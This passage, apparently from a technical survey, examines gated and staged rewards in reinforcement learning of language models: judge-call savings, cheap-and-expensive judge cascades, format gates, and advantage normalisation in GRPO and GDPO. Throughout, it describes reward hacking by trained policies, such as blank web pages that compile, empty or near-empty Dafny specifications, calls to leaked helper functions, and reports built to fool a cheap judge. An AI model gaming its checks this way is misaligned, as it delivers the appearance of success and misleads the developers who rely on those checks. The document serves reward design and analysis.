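One way to keep saving judge calls after the policy has learned to pass the gate is to judge every candidate on only part of the rubric, since this saving doesn't depend on candidates failing. If the judge grades one criterion per call, a rubric with 20 criteria needs 20 calls per candidate, so skipping half the criteria saves as many calls as skipping half the candidates.

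In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) choose the criteria with a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. After each round of verdicts, the method updates its estimate of every candidate's quality and picks the criterion that should reveal the most about the group. A criterion that every candidate will almost certainly meet is a poor choice because the verdict would add little information.

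Averaged over four datasets, a policy trained with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO on the full rubric. The same method with all the criteria scored 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO, so halving the criteria lost nearly all of that advantage. Each result rests on a single training run. The method would also work behind a gate. If 30% of responses passed the gate and the judge checked half the criteria for each, it would make 15% of the original calls.

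### Calling a strong judge when a cheap one is unsure

Another option is to score every candidate with a method that takes little compute, and use a better method that takes more only where the first score is unreliable. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to compare two answers to the same prompt. It predicts which answer is better and how uncertain that prediction is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers instead.

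A reward model's preference between two answers can be uncertain because the answers are almost equally good or because they are unlike anything in its training data. A stronger judge adds little in the first case but may well do better in the second. Xu and colleagues use the second kind of uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to the stronger judge, and they estimate it from how far a pair lies from the training data.

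They first tested the method on two sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| 42–44%, chosen at random | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| 42–44%, the most uncertain | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| All | 92.3 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending only the uncertain 42.5% of comparisons to the strong judge gave most of the improvement possible with that judge. This took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for sending them all, so time fell by a smaller percentage than the number of calls. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge than random ones, which suggests that they were harder.

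Xu and colleagues then used the method in training, with four candidates per prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 made 18.3% of the comparisons. When a similar number of comparisons were chosen at random for DeepSeek-R1, the win rate was 28.5%. These differences are small, and no run sent every comparison to DeepSeek-R1, so the results do not show how the gain compares with that from full judging.

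Comparing pairs also requires many more judge calls as groups grow. Four candidates make 6 pairs, and judging 18.3% of them takes about one call per prompt, compared with four calls to grade each candidate separately. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and judging the same share would take about 22 calls, more than the 16 needed to grade each candidate once.

### Cascades of cheap and expensive judges

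A cheap judge that grades candidates one at a time avoids this problem. If it costs *a* per candidate and sends a share *d* of its cases to a judge that costs *b*, the average cost is *a* + *d*·*b*, which replaces c₃ in the formula for the gate. Suppose the expensive judge costs $0.002, the cheap one costs 1/29 as much, and 30% of cases go to the expensive one. Even with 90% of reports passing the gate, judging would cost about $4.93 per step, almost the same as with the gate alone at a pass rate of 30%.

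The price ratio in this example comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. They and three of the cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each graded 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human grades. Jev graded all the pairs for $0.063. The language models cost 29, 325 and 66 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four.

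Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to simulate a cascade, which kept a decision model's verdict when that model's confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used a language model's. They divided the benchmark material into nine sets, and on seven of them a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language model for less than half its cost. On HealthBench, which consists of chatbot replies to health questions, matching the language model took 15.6% of its cost. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, it took 99.8%, because Jev's confidence did not indicate when its verdicts were wrong.

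The cascades added little accuracy. With thresholds chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the largest average gain for a cascade starting with Jev was 1.5 percentage points over the best single judge. A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive judge only if the cheap judge is right on some cases that the expensive one gets wrong, and the two kinds of judge mostly made the same mistakes. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated the error in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

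Rao and Callison-Burch did not train a policy with these cascades. In training, the policy could learn to write reports that the cheap judge confidently overrates, and those reports would never reach the expensive judge. The shared errors suggest that sending them to the expensive judge would often not help.

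## How the gate changes what the policy is trained to do

A gate changes what training rewards, even if the developer added it only to save money on judge calls. The judge never reads a report that fails the gate, but the training algorithm still needs a reward for it, which is 0 in the running example. The update is the same as if the judge had read the report and scored it 0. A failed report that the judge would have scored 0.8 therefore gets the same reward as one it would have scored 0.1.

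Let p be the pass rate and q the judge's average score for the reports that pass. The expected reward for a report is

E[R] = p × q + (1 − p) × 0 = pq

If a fraction p of reports pass the gate and the judge gives them an average score of q, the expected reward is pq, because failed reports get zero. If the judge scored every report and the failures averaged f, the expected reward would be pq + (1 − p)f. The gate therefore takes away the score each failed report would have received, and the failed reports that the judge would have scored highest lose the most.

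Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which is the gradient. By the product rule,

∇(pq) = q∇p + p∇q

The first term trains the policy to pass more often, and the second trains it to improve the reports that pass. The second term is multiplied by p, so it is close to zero when few reports pass. The table shows how much a small improvement in the pass rate or in the quality of passing reports raises the expected reward, when passing reports average 0.6.

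| Pass rate | Gain from raising the pass rate by 0.01 | Gain from raising the average score by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0060 | 0.0005 |
| 30% | 0.0060 | 0.0030 |
| 90% | 0.0060 | 0.0090 |

At a pass rate of 5%, the pressure to pass the gate is twelve times the pressure to improve quality. The judge also grades only about 410 of the 8,192 reports in a step, so the policy gets less information about quality. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales both pressures but doesn't provide scores for the ungraded reports.

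The actual balance also depends on how easily the policy can change p and q, and raising one can lower the other. For example, if the policy learns to get weak reports through the gate, p rises and q falls.

With two checks before the judge, the expected reward is p₁p₂q, and the weight on each factor is the product of the other two. Suppose 90% of reports parse, 5% of those cite only real sources, and the judge gives passing reports an average score of 0.5. The weights are then 0.025 on parsing, 0.45 on citing real sources and 0.045 on quality. The smallest factor gets the largest weight. If nearly every report passed both checks and the judge's average score was 0.1, most of the weight would be on quality.

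### Cautious and ambitious reports

Suppose the policy can write two kinds of report. A safe report cites one source and says little, while an ambitious one cites 14 and says much more. If each citation has an independent 5% chance of being invented, the safe report passes the gate 95% of the time and the ambitious one about 50%. Suppose also that the judge would give safe reports an average score of 0.4 and ambitious ones 0.7, whether or not they pass the gate.

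| Style | Pass rate | Reward from the judge alone | Reward behind the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Ambitious | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The judge alone scores the ambitious style much higher than the safe one, but the gated reward is slightly higher for the safe style, even though the lookup and the judge both work perfectly.

The ambitious style would earn more reward on average than the safe style if it passed the gate more than 54% of the time. The policy might reach that rate by learning to cite more accurately, but switching to the safe style may be easier. Once the policy rarely writes ambitious reports, it also gets little practice at citing many sources correctly.

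The reward for failure determines how much risk is worthwhile. If a failed report gets 0.1 instead of 0, the safe style averages 0.385 and the ambitious one 0.40, so training now favors the ambitious style. If a failed report gets −1, the averages are 0.33 and −0.15. A developer who lowers the reward for failure to deter invented sources therefore also deters ambitious reports.

Whether this caution is a distortion depends on what a failed report is worth to its reader. If a single invented source makes the whole report worthless, as it might in a court filing, the gated reward measures the report's real value and the safe style is the better choice. If an editor can remove the invented source and the remaining report is worth 0.6, the ambitious style is worth 0.65 on average and the safe one no more than 0.40. Code that does not compile is usually worthless too, but a report with a misplaced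 bracket in its reference list is still useful once an editor fixes it.

Giving a zero to every solution that fails the check also makes sense only if failure means something is wrong with the solution. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes checks for which this is a fairly safe assumption, such as public unit tests, explicit constraints, and a language model that searches a solution for specific errors. Failing one of these checks is evidence that the solution is wrong, but passing shows only that the check found no fault. It therefore makes sense to have a judge grade the solutions that pass, since the check reveals least about them. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference have the opposite problem: they can reject correct answers, so a zero from them is less trustworthy.

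### Requirements that extra quality cannot buy off

When the reward is a weighted sum, a response can break any requirement and make up for it with enough quality elsewhere. A gate prevents this, which is the main argument for accepting its side effects.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used a gate for this purpose. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters and freely available weights, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change an existing software repository. One set of hidden tests checked the requested change, and another set checked that existing features still worked. The reward was

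R = G × (share of the tests for the requested change that pass)

where G is 1 if every test of existing behaviour passes and 0 otherwise. A solution that passes 3 of 12 tests for the new feature and breaks nothing gets 0.25. A solution that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0.

An equal-weight average of the two shares would give the second kind of solution 0.995, but only 0.958 to a solution that passes 11 of the 12 new tests and breaks nothing. The policy would therefore earn a higher reward by breaking an old feature to complete a new one. Mehta and colleagues write that under the gate there is "no exchange rate" between old features and new ones.

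Their gate protects correctness but does not save computation. The tests replace a judge, and all of them run at the end of each attempt.

The trained model did better than the original on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing repositories, its success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Mehta and colleagues also compared the two models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved. One task was to stop a website's elements from jumping around as pages loaded, while keeping everything visible. The original model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components. The trained model first noted what had to stay, and kept those components.

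This fits the incentive that the gate creates, but Mehta and colleagues report no run without the gate, so its share of the improvement is unknown and may be small. The original model already kept every existing test passing in 84% of its failed attempts at DeepSWE, so there were few regressions to correct. If the pass rate was similarly high in training, the reward depended mostly on whether the model completed the requested change. The other 700 training tasks, set in a command-line environment, had no tests of existing behaviour and therefore no gate. The model also improved on command-line benchmarks, rising from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

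*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for gating by describing a training run that went wrong. The reward added points for good behaviour, such as grounding an answer instead of guessing, to points for a correct answer. The policy could therefore earn the behaviour points with wrong answers, and after about 1,300 steps it had settled into doing so. When correctness c and behaviour b are added, the gradient term that encourages good behaviour is ∇b, however bad the answer is. Multiplying them instead changes that term to c∇b, which vanishes when the answer is wrong.

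The same work recommends a smooth gate over a hard one. Its better reason is that a smooth gate, like any soft gate, gives some credit for an almost correct answer. Its weaker reason is that the jump from 0 to 1 makes the reward non-differentiable and updates unstable. But GRPO and similar methods never differentiate the reward, and the expected reward pq varies smoothly with the policy's parameters even when each gate is 0 or 1.

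The proposed gate is f × σ(f), where f measures correctness and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If f runs from 0 to 1, a half-correct answer gets 43% of the value of a fully correct one, compared with 50% under a gate proportional to f. The smooth gate thus brings back a trade-off between correctness and behaviour, so good behaviour can still make up for a partly wrong answer.

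### Cheap checks gain priority

A response that fails a gate earns nothing from the later stages of the reward, however well it would have scored there. That suits a requirement as serious as not breaking working software. But in a reward designed to save judge calls, checks are put in the gate because they take little compute, regardless of how important they are.

In the running example, a parser can detect a malformed reference list almost for free, but only the judge can detect that a source contradicts the report's main claim. An excellent report with a misplaced bracket gets 0. A report whose main claim is wrong might get 0.3 from the judge, so training would reinforce that report over the first. Most readers would rather have the first report and fix the bracket. A small deduction for bad formatting, like the one in *MENLO*, would rank the two correctly, but the developer would then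 have to pay to judge both.

When the reward is a product, the order of the checks affects only how much compute they use, because a report that fails either check gets 0 regardless of which runs first. Format takes priority because it is part of the gate, not because of when it is checked. With accumulated credit, the order also affects the reward, because failing an early stage blocks the credit for later ones. A developer who orders those stages by compute is therefore also deciding which achievements earn credit on their own.

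Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, worked out how credit for format competes with credit for correctness. In their formula, a correct answer gets α, a wrong answer in the required format gets β, and anything else gets γ. An answer without the format cannot count as correct. If C is the probability of a correct answer and F the probability of the right format, the expected reward is

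E[R] = γ + (α − β)C + (β − γ)F

The right format adds β − γ to the reward, and a correct answer adds a further α − β. Zhou and colleagues show that the gradient has two parts. One reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β)C, and the other reinforces reasoning that leads to the right format, with weight (β − γ)F.

Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time and formats its answer correctly 90% of the time. Correctness then has a weight of 0.009 and format a weight of 0.09, so format weighs ten times as much even though it adds only a ninth as much to the reward. On an easier question that the policy answers correctly 50% of the time, the weights are 0.45 and 0.09. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy will tend to optimize for format on hard questions where the format is easy.

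These weights overstate the pull toward the correct format once the policy has nearly mastered it, because few outputs are left to fix. In a simple model where one logistic parameter controls each success rate, the pull toward format is 0.1 × F × (1 − F). When F is 90%, the pull is 0.009, about the same as the pull toward correct answers on the hard question. When F is 50%, it is 0.025, nearly three times as large, so format competes most with correctness while the policy is still learning the format.

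The formula also shows that a negative reward for wrong answers does not necessarily remove the incentive, because only the differences between the three levels matter. For instance, the earlier stage of iCoder's training used penalties of −1 and −0.5, which still made compiling worth 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that divides each part of the reward by its current success rate, which the developer can estimate from the batch. On the hard question above, it would raise the correctness part from 0.9 to 90 and leave the format part at about 0.11. But at a 1% success rate, the estimate could depend on a few lucky answers, and the correction would magnify any error in it.

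### When only the cheap check pays

If nearly every candidate that passes the format check fails the next stage, the policy is in effect trained on format alone. A small experiment tested this extreme case by rewarding only format, without a staged reward. It used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on 100 school mathematics problems, with an instruction to put the final answer between tags. Other runs rewarded correctness or a weighted sum of format and correctness. The table gives the share of outputs with the right format and the share with the right answer, before and after 100 steps.

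| Reward | Right format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correctness only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Training on format alone quickly destroyed most of the model's ability to solve the problems. After 20 steps, 97% of outputs had the right format but only 6% had the right answer. Training on correctness alone damaged the format in the same way. In both cases, the policy neglected what the reward left out. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between runs are unreliable, but the fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

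The weighted sum improved both measures, and correctness rose only slightly less than when it was the whole reward. About a quarter of the model's answers were already correct at the start of that run and could earn the larger part of the reward, an advantage that a staged reward can lack.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek, using a rule-based reward with no judge. The reward gave no credit for correctness to an output that hit the length limit. About 90% of outputs hit the 1,024-token limit, so correct answers could add almost nothing to the policy's reward. The run therefore improved only the model's formatting and its ability to finish within the limit.

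The cause was the token limit, not the difficulty of the problems. Greek takes about 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English in these models, so a limit that looks adequate for English can be too low for Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos raised the limit to 1,536 tokens for the final run. The share of answers without the requested final line then fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, while it barely changed in a control run with random rewards. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%, but the researchers do not count this as a gain, because changing only the random seed in an earlier stage of training had moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points.

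Mehta and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving attempts that hit a length limit out of the update.

### Trivial outputs that pass

The policy's safest option is an output that passes every check but does almost nothing. If the gate is the only source of reward, that output receives the full reward.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports a clear case from training a policy to write small web applications. In one run, the reward came only from a compiler and a linter, which looks for common mistakes in code. About 74% of the applications compiled but displayed a blank page. In one, the policy wrote a heading, "Crop Rotation Planner", and a few labelled boxes, followed by repeated, meaningless tokens. When the reward also included a language-model judge that read the code and assessed whether it did the task, the policy stopped producing these pages.

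Adding a judge after the gate does not always remove the incentive to produce trivial outputs. Suppose a trivial output always passes the gate and gets a score of t from the judge, while a serious attempt passes with probability p, scores q if it passes, and earns zero if it fails. The trivial output earns more on average whenever t is greater than pq. If t is 0.1 and q is 0.6, serious attempts earn more only if they pass more than one time in six, which they may not do early in training on a hard task.

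Partial credit can make this worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a policy to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification, which states precisely what the program should do. Programs that built but failed verification still earned part of the reward, and the policy drifted toward templates that built. Its outputs quickly became short and repetitive.

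Some trivial programs in that run passed the verifier because their specifications were too weak. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number passed. Other prompts accidentally included a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy called it.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos looked for such outputs before training. They wrote 28 kinds of test outputs designed to exploit their reward, and found that a draft of the reward gave full marks to fluent Greek text that contained no calculation. They then added a gate that gives no credit for format or language unless the reasoning contains an intermediate value other than the final answer. They deliberately did not require a minimum length, because padding would satisfy it.

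### The four stages of SpecRL

In *SpecRL*'s staged reward, a trivial output would have scored higher than most serious attempts. The policy does the reverse of the usual Dafny task: it is given a finished program and has to write the specification, along with notes that help the verifier complete its proof.

The verifier can prove that the program obeys a specification, but not that the specification is informative. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification "the result is at least as large as every element" is true, but it would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Every program obeys a specification that consists only of the word "true".

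To measure how much a specification rules out, the researchers ran each program on sample inputs and replaced the real outputs with wrong ones. They call each pair of an input and a wrong output a spectest. For the list above, the real output is 5, and three spectests replace it with 14, 100 and 3. A fourth gives 99 as the largest element of an empty list. The weak specification, which here applies only to non-empty lists, rejects one of the four. Also requiring the result to be an element of the list raises this to three.

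The reward has four stages, and a candidate that fails one skips the rest.

| Stage | Credit | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The output contains a Dafny file that a program can extract | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The verifier proves that the program obeys the specification | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The specification rejects the spectests | 0.50 × share rejected | up to 1.00 |

If both specifications of the list program verify, the weaker one gets 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. No language model acts as a judge during training, although language models helped to build the spectests. Some of the gating is unavoidable, since a file that does not compile cannot verify. The gate before the last stage is a design choice, because spectests can run on a specification that has not verified. The purpose of this gate is correctness.

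Under these four stages alone, a specification containing only "true" would get 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would get 0.20. Suppose a serious attempt always compiles, verifies with probability v, and rejects 80% of the spectests if it verifies. Its expected reward is 0.20 + 0.70v, which exceeds 0.50 only if v is above 43%. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's specifications verified 1.7% of the time on the main test set. The training programs are shorter and probably easier, but for many of them "true" would still have had a higher expected reward than a serious attempt.

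The researchers therefore gave a reward of 0 to such empty specifications, and to candidates that changed the program or told the verifier to assume something without proof. An empty specification now earns less than any serious attempt that compiles. But a specification that requires almost nothing, such as "the largest element is at least −1", may avoid the zero if it does not match a known empty form. It would then earn 0.50, and only the last stage would train the policy to write a stronger one.

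The credit for verification causes this problem. If the reward were the gate multiplied by the share of spectests rejected, an empty specification would get 0 without any special rule. But the policy would get no reward for the great majority of its early attempts, including those that came close.

A more finely graded last stage also changed what the policy learned. The researchers compared a graded reward, the share of spectests a specification rejects, with a yes-or-no reward for specifications that are provably at least as strong as a reference. In one example, a program searches a list for a name, and the reference specification rejects only 2 of 8 spectests. The policy trained with the yes-or-no reward wrote a specification that rejects 5. This earned full reward because it was stronger than the reference, so rejecting more spectests would have earned nothing extra. The policy trained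 with the graded reward wrote one that rejects all 8. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter policy rejected 18.2% of spectests before either kind of training, 17.6% after training with the yes-or-no stage, and 24.3% after training with the graded stage.

The researchers retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy without the spectest stage and then without the verification stage to find out what each part of the reward contributed. The table gives results for single attempts on the main test set.

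| Training | Specifications that verify | Spectests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| All four stages | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the spectest stage | less than 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without the verification stage | less than 1.72% | 29.42% |

Without the verification stage, the policy rejected the most spectests, but its programs passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. One way to reject every spectest is to write a specification that forbids all outputs, including correct ones. No working program could satisfy it, but without verification the reward would not penalize it.

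This result supports gating on correctness, but it does not isolate the gate's effect, because the run probably removed both the gate and the 0.30 credit for verification. The run's formula drops the credit and does not state whether spectests still counted only for specifications that verified. However, *SpecRL* describes the run as a test of whether the gate is needed, and the verification rate fell below its starting point. That fall would have been unlikely with the gate in place, since verifying would still have been the only way to earn the 0.50 for spectests. A further run that kept the gate and dropped only the credit would show which of them mattered.

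Scoring took 47.8% of each training step, more than updating the policy (26.2%) or generating the candidates (14.2%). Verification used 53.5% of the time spent on Dafny's checks, and the spectests used 28.0%. Training four policies of different sizes took about 3,160 GPU-hours in total. Building the spectests was a one-time job that cost about $250.

Verification comes before the spectests because it is more important, even though it is much slower. If the spectests ran first and gave credit immediately, the policy could again earn credit for specifications that its program violates. A developer could safely run them first by withholding their credit until the specification verified. Under SpecRL's accumulated credit, this would save no verification, since even a specification that rejects no spectests may still earn the 0.30. If the stage scores were multiplied instead, such a specification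 would get 0 and the verifier could skip it.

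## Why the effect depends on how many candidates pass

The expected reward pq gives quality little weight when few reports pass. GRPO also ties the judge's influence to the pass rate, because it compares each report only with the others in its group. The same score can strongly reinforce a report, weakly reinforce it or discourage it, depending on how many of the other reports passed the gate. The arithmetic is the same whether the gate is meant to save judge calls or to prevent reward hacking.

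### Four groups of eight

The table shows groups of eight reports from the running example. Reports that fail the checks get 0, and the judge scores the rest. The last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as GLM-5's developers do for agent tasks.

| Reports that pass | Judge's scores | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 for all eight | 0 for all eight |
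| One | 0.05 | 2.65; failures −0.38 | 0.04; failures −0.01 |
| One | 0.95 | 2.65; failures −0.38 | 0.83; failures −0.12 |
| Two | 0.9 and 0.3 | 2.5 and 0.5; failures −0.5 | 0.75 and 0.15; failures −0.15 |
| All eight | four of 0.9, four of 0.3 | 1 and −1 | 0.3 and −0.3 |

When no report passes, the rewards have no effect on the policy. If the developer also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, the update then consists only of that penalty. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that the penalty can then make the policy unlearn things on hard prompts.

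When only one of the eight reports passes, with a score of r, the group's mean is r/8 and its standard deviation is √7 × r/8. The passing report lies 7r/8 above the mean, so its advantage is 7/√7 = √7, or about 2.65, and r cancels out. A barely acceptable report therefore gets the same reinforcement as an outstanding one, and the judge's score doesn't affect the policy update. A developer who uses the standard formula could replace the judge call with any positive number, unless the judge might have given exactly 0.

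When two of the eight reports pass, the weaker one scores 0.3 and the group's mean is only 0.15, so training reinforces it. When all eight pass, the mean is 0.6, so training discourages a report with the same 0.3. Both updates are consistent with the reward, since 0.3 is better than 0 and worse than 0.9. But if the weak report passed because it cited one source and said little, training strengthens that habit at the stage when there are few better reports to compare it with.

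A passing report is discouraged only if its score is below the average score of the passing reports multiplied by the share of reports that pass. This threshold rises as the policy gets better at passing the gate. If half the passing reports get 0.9 and half get 0.3, the reports with 0.3 have an advantage of 0.5 when two of the eight pass, 0 when four pass, −0.41 when six pass and −1 when all pass.

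### How often each kind of group occurs

If every report passes independently with the same probability, the four kinds of group occur this often:

| Pass rate | None pass | One passes | Two to seven pass | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% | 0% |
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 74% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97% | 2% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% |

If each report passes with probability p, a report that passes is the only one in its group of eight to do so with probability (1 − p)⁷. At a pass rate of 5%, this means that about 70% of the judge calls have no effect on the update under the standard formula. At a pass rate of 30%, the share falls to 8%. The gate saves the most judge calls when the pass rate is low, but most of the remaining calls are then wasted.

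When rewards are only 0 or 1, groups in which every candidate passes are wasted too. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G candidates has no differences in reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a candidate passes. Adding a judge after the gate makes most of the all-pass groups (the p^G term) useful, because passing reports usually get different scores.

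Prompts also differ in difficulty, which makes empty groups far more common than they would be if every prompt had the average pass rate. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 60% and the other half 0%, the average is 30%, but about half the groups are empty instead of 6%. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward at all on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass through the training data with GRPO reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

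### When all the scores are close together

When the pass rate is high, dividing by the standard deviation is more likely to magnify noise in the judge's scores. If all eight reports pass, four with a score of 0.80 and four with 0.82, their advantages are −1 and 1.

A single failure in the group almost removes this effect. If one of the reports that scored 0.80 had failed the gate, the standard deviation would rise from 0.01 to 0.27, and the passing reports would have advantages of 0.34 and 0.41, a gap of 0.07 instead of 2. Judge noise therefore matters most late in training, when nearly all reports pass and groups without a failure become common.

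The noise can be large. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, had a 20-billion-parameter judge grade the same answers to visual reasoning problems four times on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance between repeats averaged 0.026, a typical error of about 0.16. Subtracting the group's mean does not remove such errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often they turn a positive advantage negative, assuming they are independent and normally distributed. With an error of 0.16 and a group of eight, a report that is truly 0.1 better than its group's average would be discouraged about a quarter of the time, and one that is 0.3 better about 2% of the time.

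Dividing by the standard deviation leaves those signs unchanged but makes the update noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the mean squared error of a group's normalised update. If the noise stays the same and the variance of the group's rewards falls to a quarter of its original value, this bound becomes four times as large.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in training a model to recommend products. The reward was an average over up to 40 people's choices, so a list that matched one person's choice could get the same advantage as one that matched everyone's. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the measured distance from the reference copy jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The division does not always do this much damage, since another model trained normally once the developers also controlled the length of its outputs.

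### Leaving out the standard deviation

Without the division, the judge's score affects the size of the advantage even when only one report passes. A lone passing report that scores 0.95 gets an advantage 19 times as large as one that scores 0.05. Scores of 0.80 and 0.82 produce advantages of only −0.01 and 0.01. Leaving out the division never changes the sign of an advantage, so the weak report in the group with two passes is still reinforced.

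The updates also become smaller overall. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages shrink by a factor of nearly three when one candidate in eight is correct, and by a factor of up to ten in groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate can offset the average reduction, but the relative weights of the groups still change. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the updates at a convenient size without magnifying the advantages in groups whose rewards hardly differ.

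In experiments, leaving the division out has mostly helped when a judge or another graded scorer supplies the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved results with noisy, finely graded rewards and made no difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to forecast events, the division did harm even without judge noise. The reward was a scoring rule that gives the highest score, on average, for honest probabilities. With the division, the policy's probabilities became too extreme, although it picked the right outcome about as often as without it.

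### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO can also lose information when a developer adds several rewards together before normalising. In *GDPO*, which describes a method from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example with two candidates and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose one candidate earns neither reward. If the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases, so a candidate that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as one that earns only one.

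GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. In the example, the better candidate's advantage is 1 if it earns one reward and 2 if it earns both. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it divides by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation.) Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

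Normalising each reward separately does not always distinguish candidates with the same total. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example in which three candidates each have a total of 1, two from the first reward and one from the second. They state that GDPO would give these candidates nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages would all be zero. Each candidate has exactly one of the two rewards, so its two normalised values are equal in size and opposite in sign, and they cancel.

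In the first experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division stopped the policy from learning the format at all, probably because correctness had a range six times as wide as format's. Without the division, format therefore contributed little to the update. With the division, format differences get full strength in any group whose correctness scores are tied. So although the division magnifies judge noise, it can also help a policy learn a small but reliable reward.

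### A length reward that depends on correctness

In the second experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer within the limit earned another. In some runs, a gate counted the length point only if the answer was correct. Rules determined both rewards, and the gate was meant to give correctness priority, not to save computation.

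Without the gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get 1 point. With the gate, the short wrong answer gets 0, the long correct one still gets 1, and a short correct one gets 2. The table shows the effect on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. "Over length" is the share of answers that exceeded 4,000 tokens.

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over length | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over length |
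|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Before this training, the model's accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit. Three of the four runs made answers shorter but less accurate, and only GDPO with the gate improved both measures. The gate raised accuracy under both algorithms but weakened the pressure to be brief, since wrong answers no longer earn any reward for being short. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so gaps of a few points are uncertain. On four other benchmarks, GDPO with the gate beat GRPO with the gate by 0.2 to 3 points.

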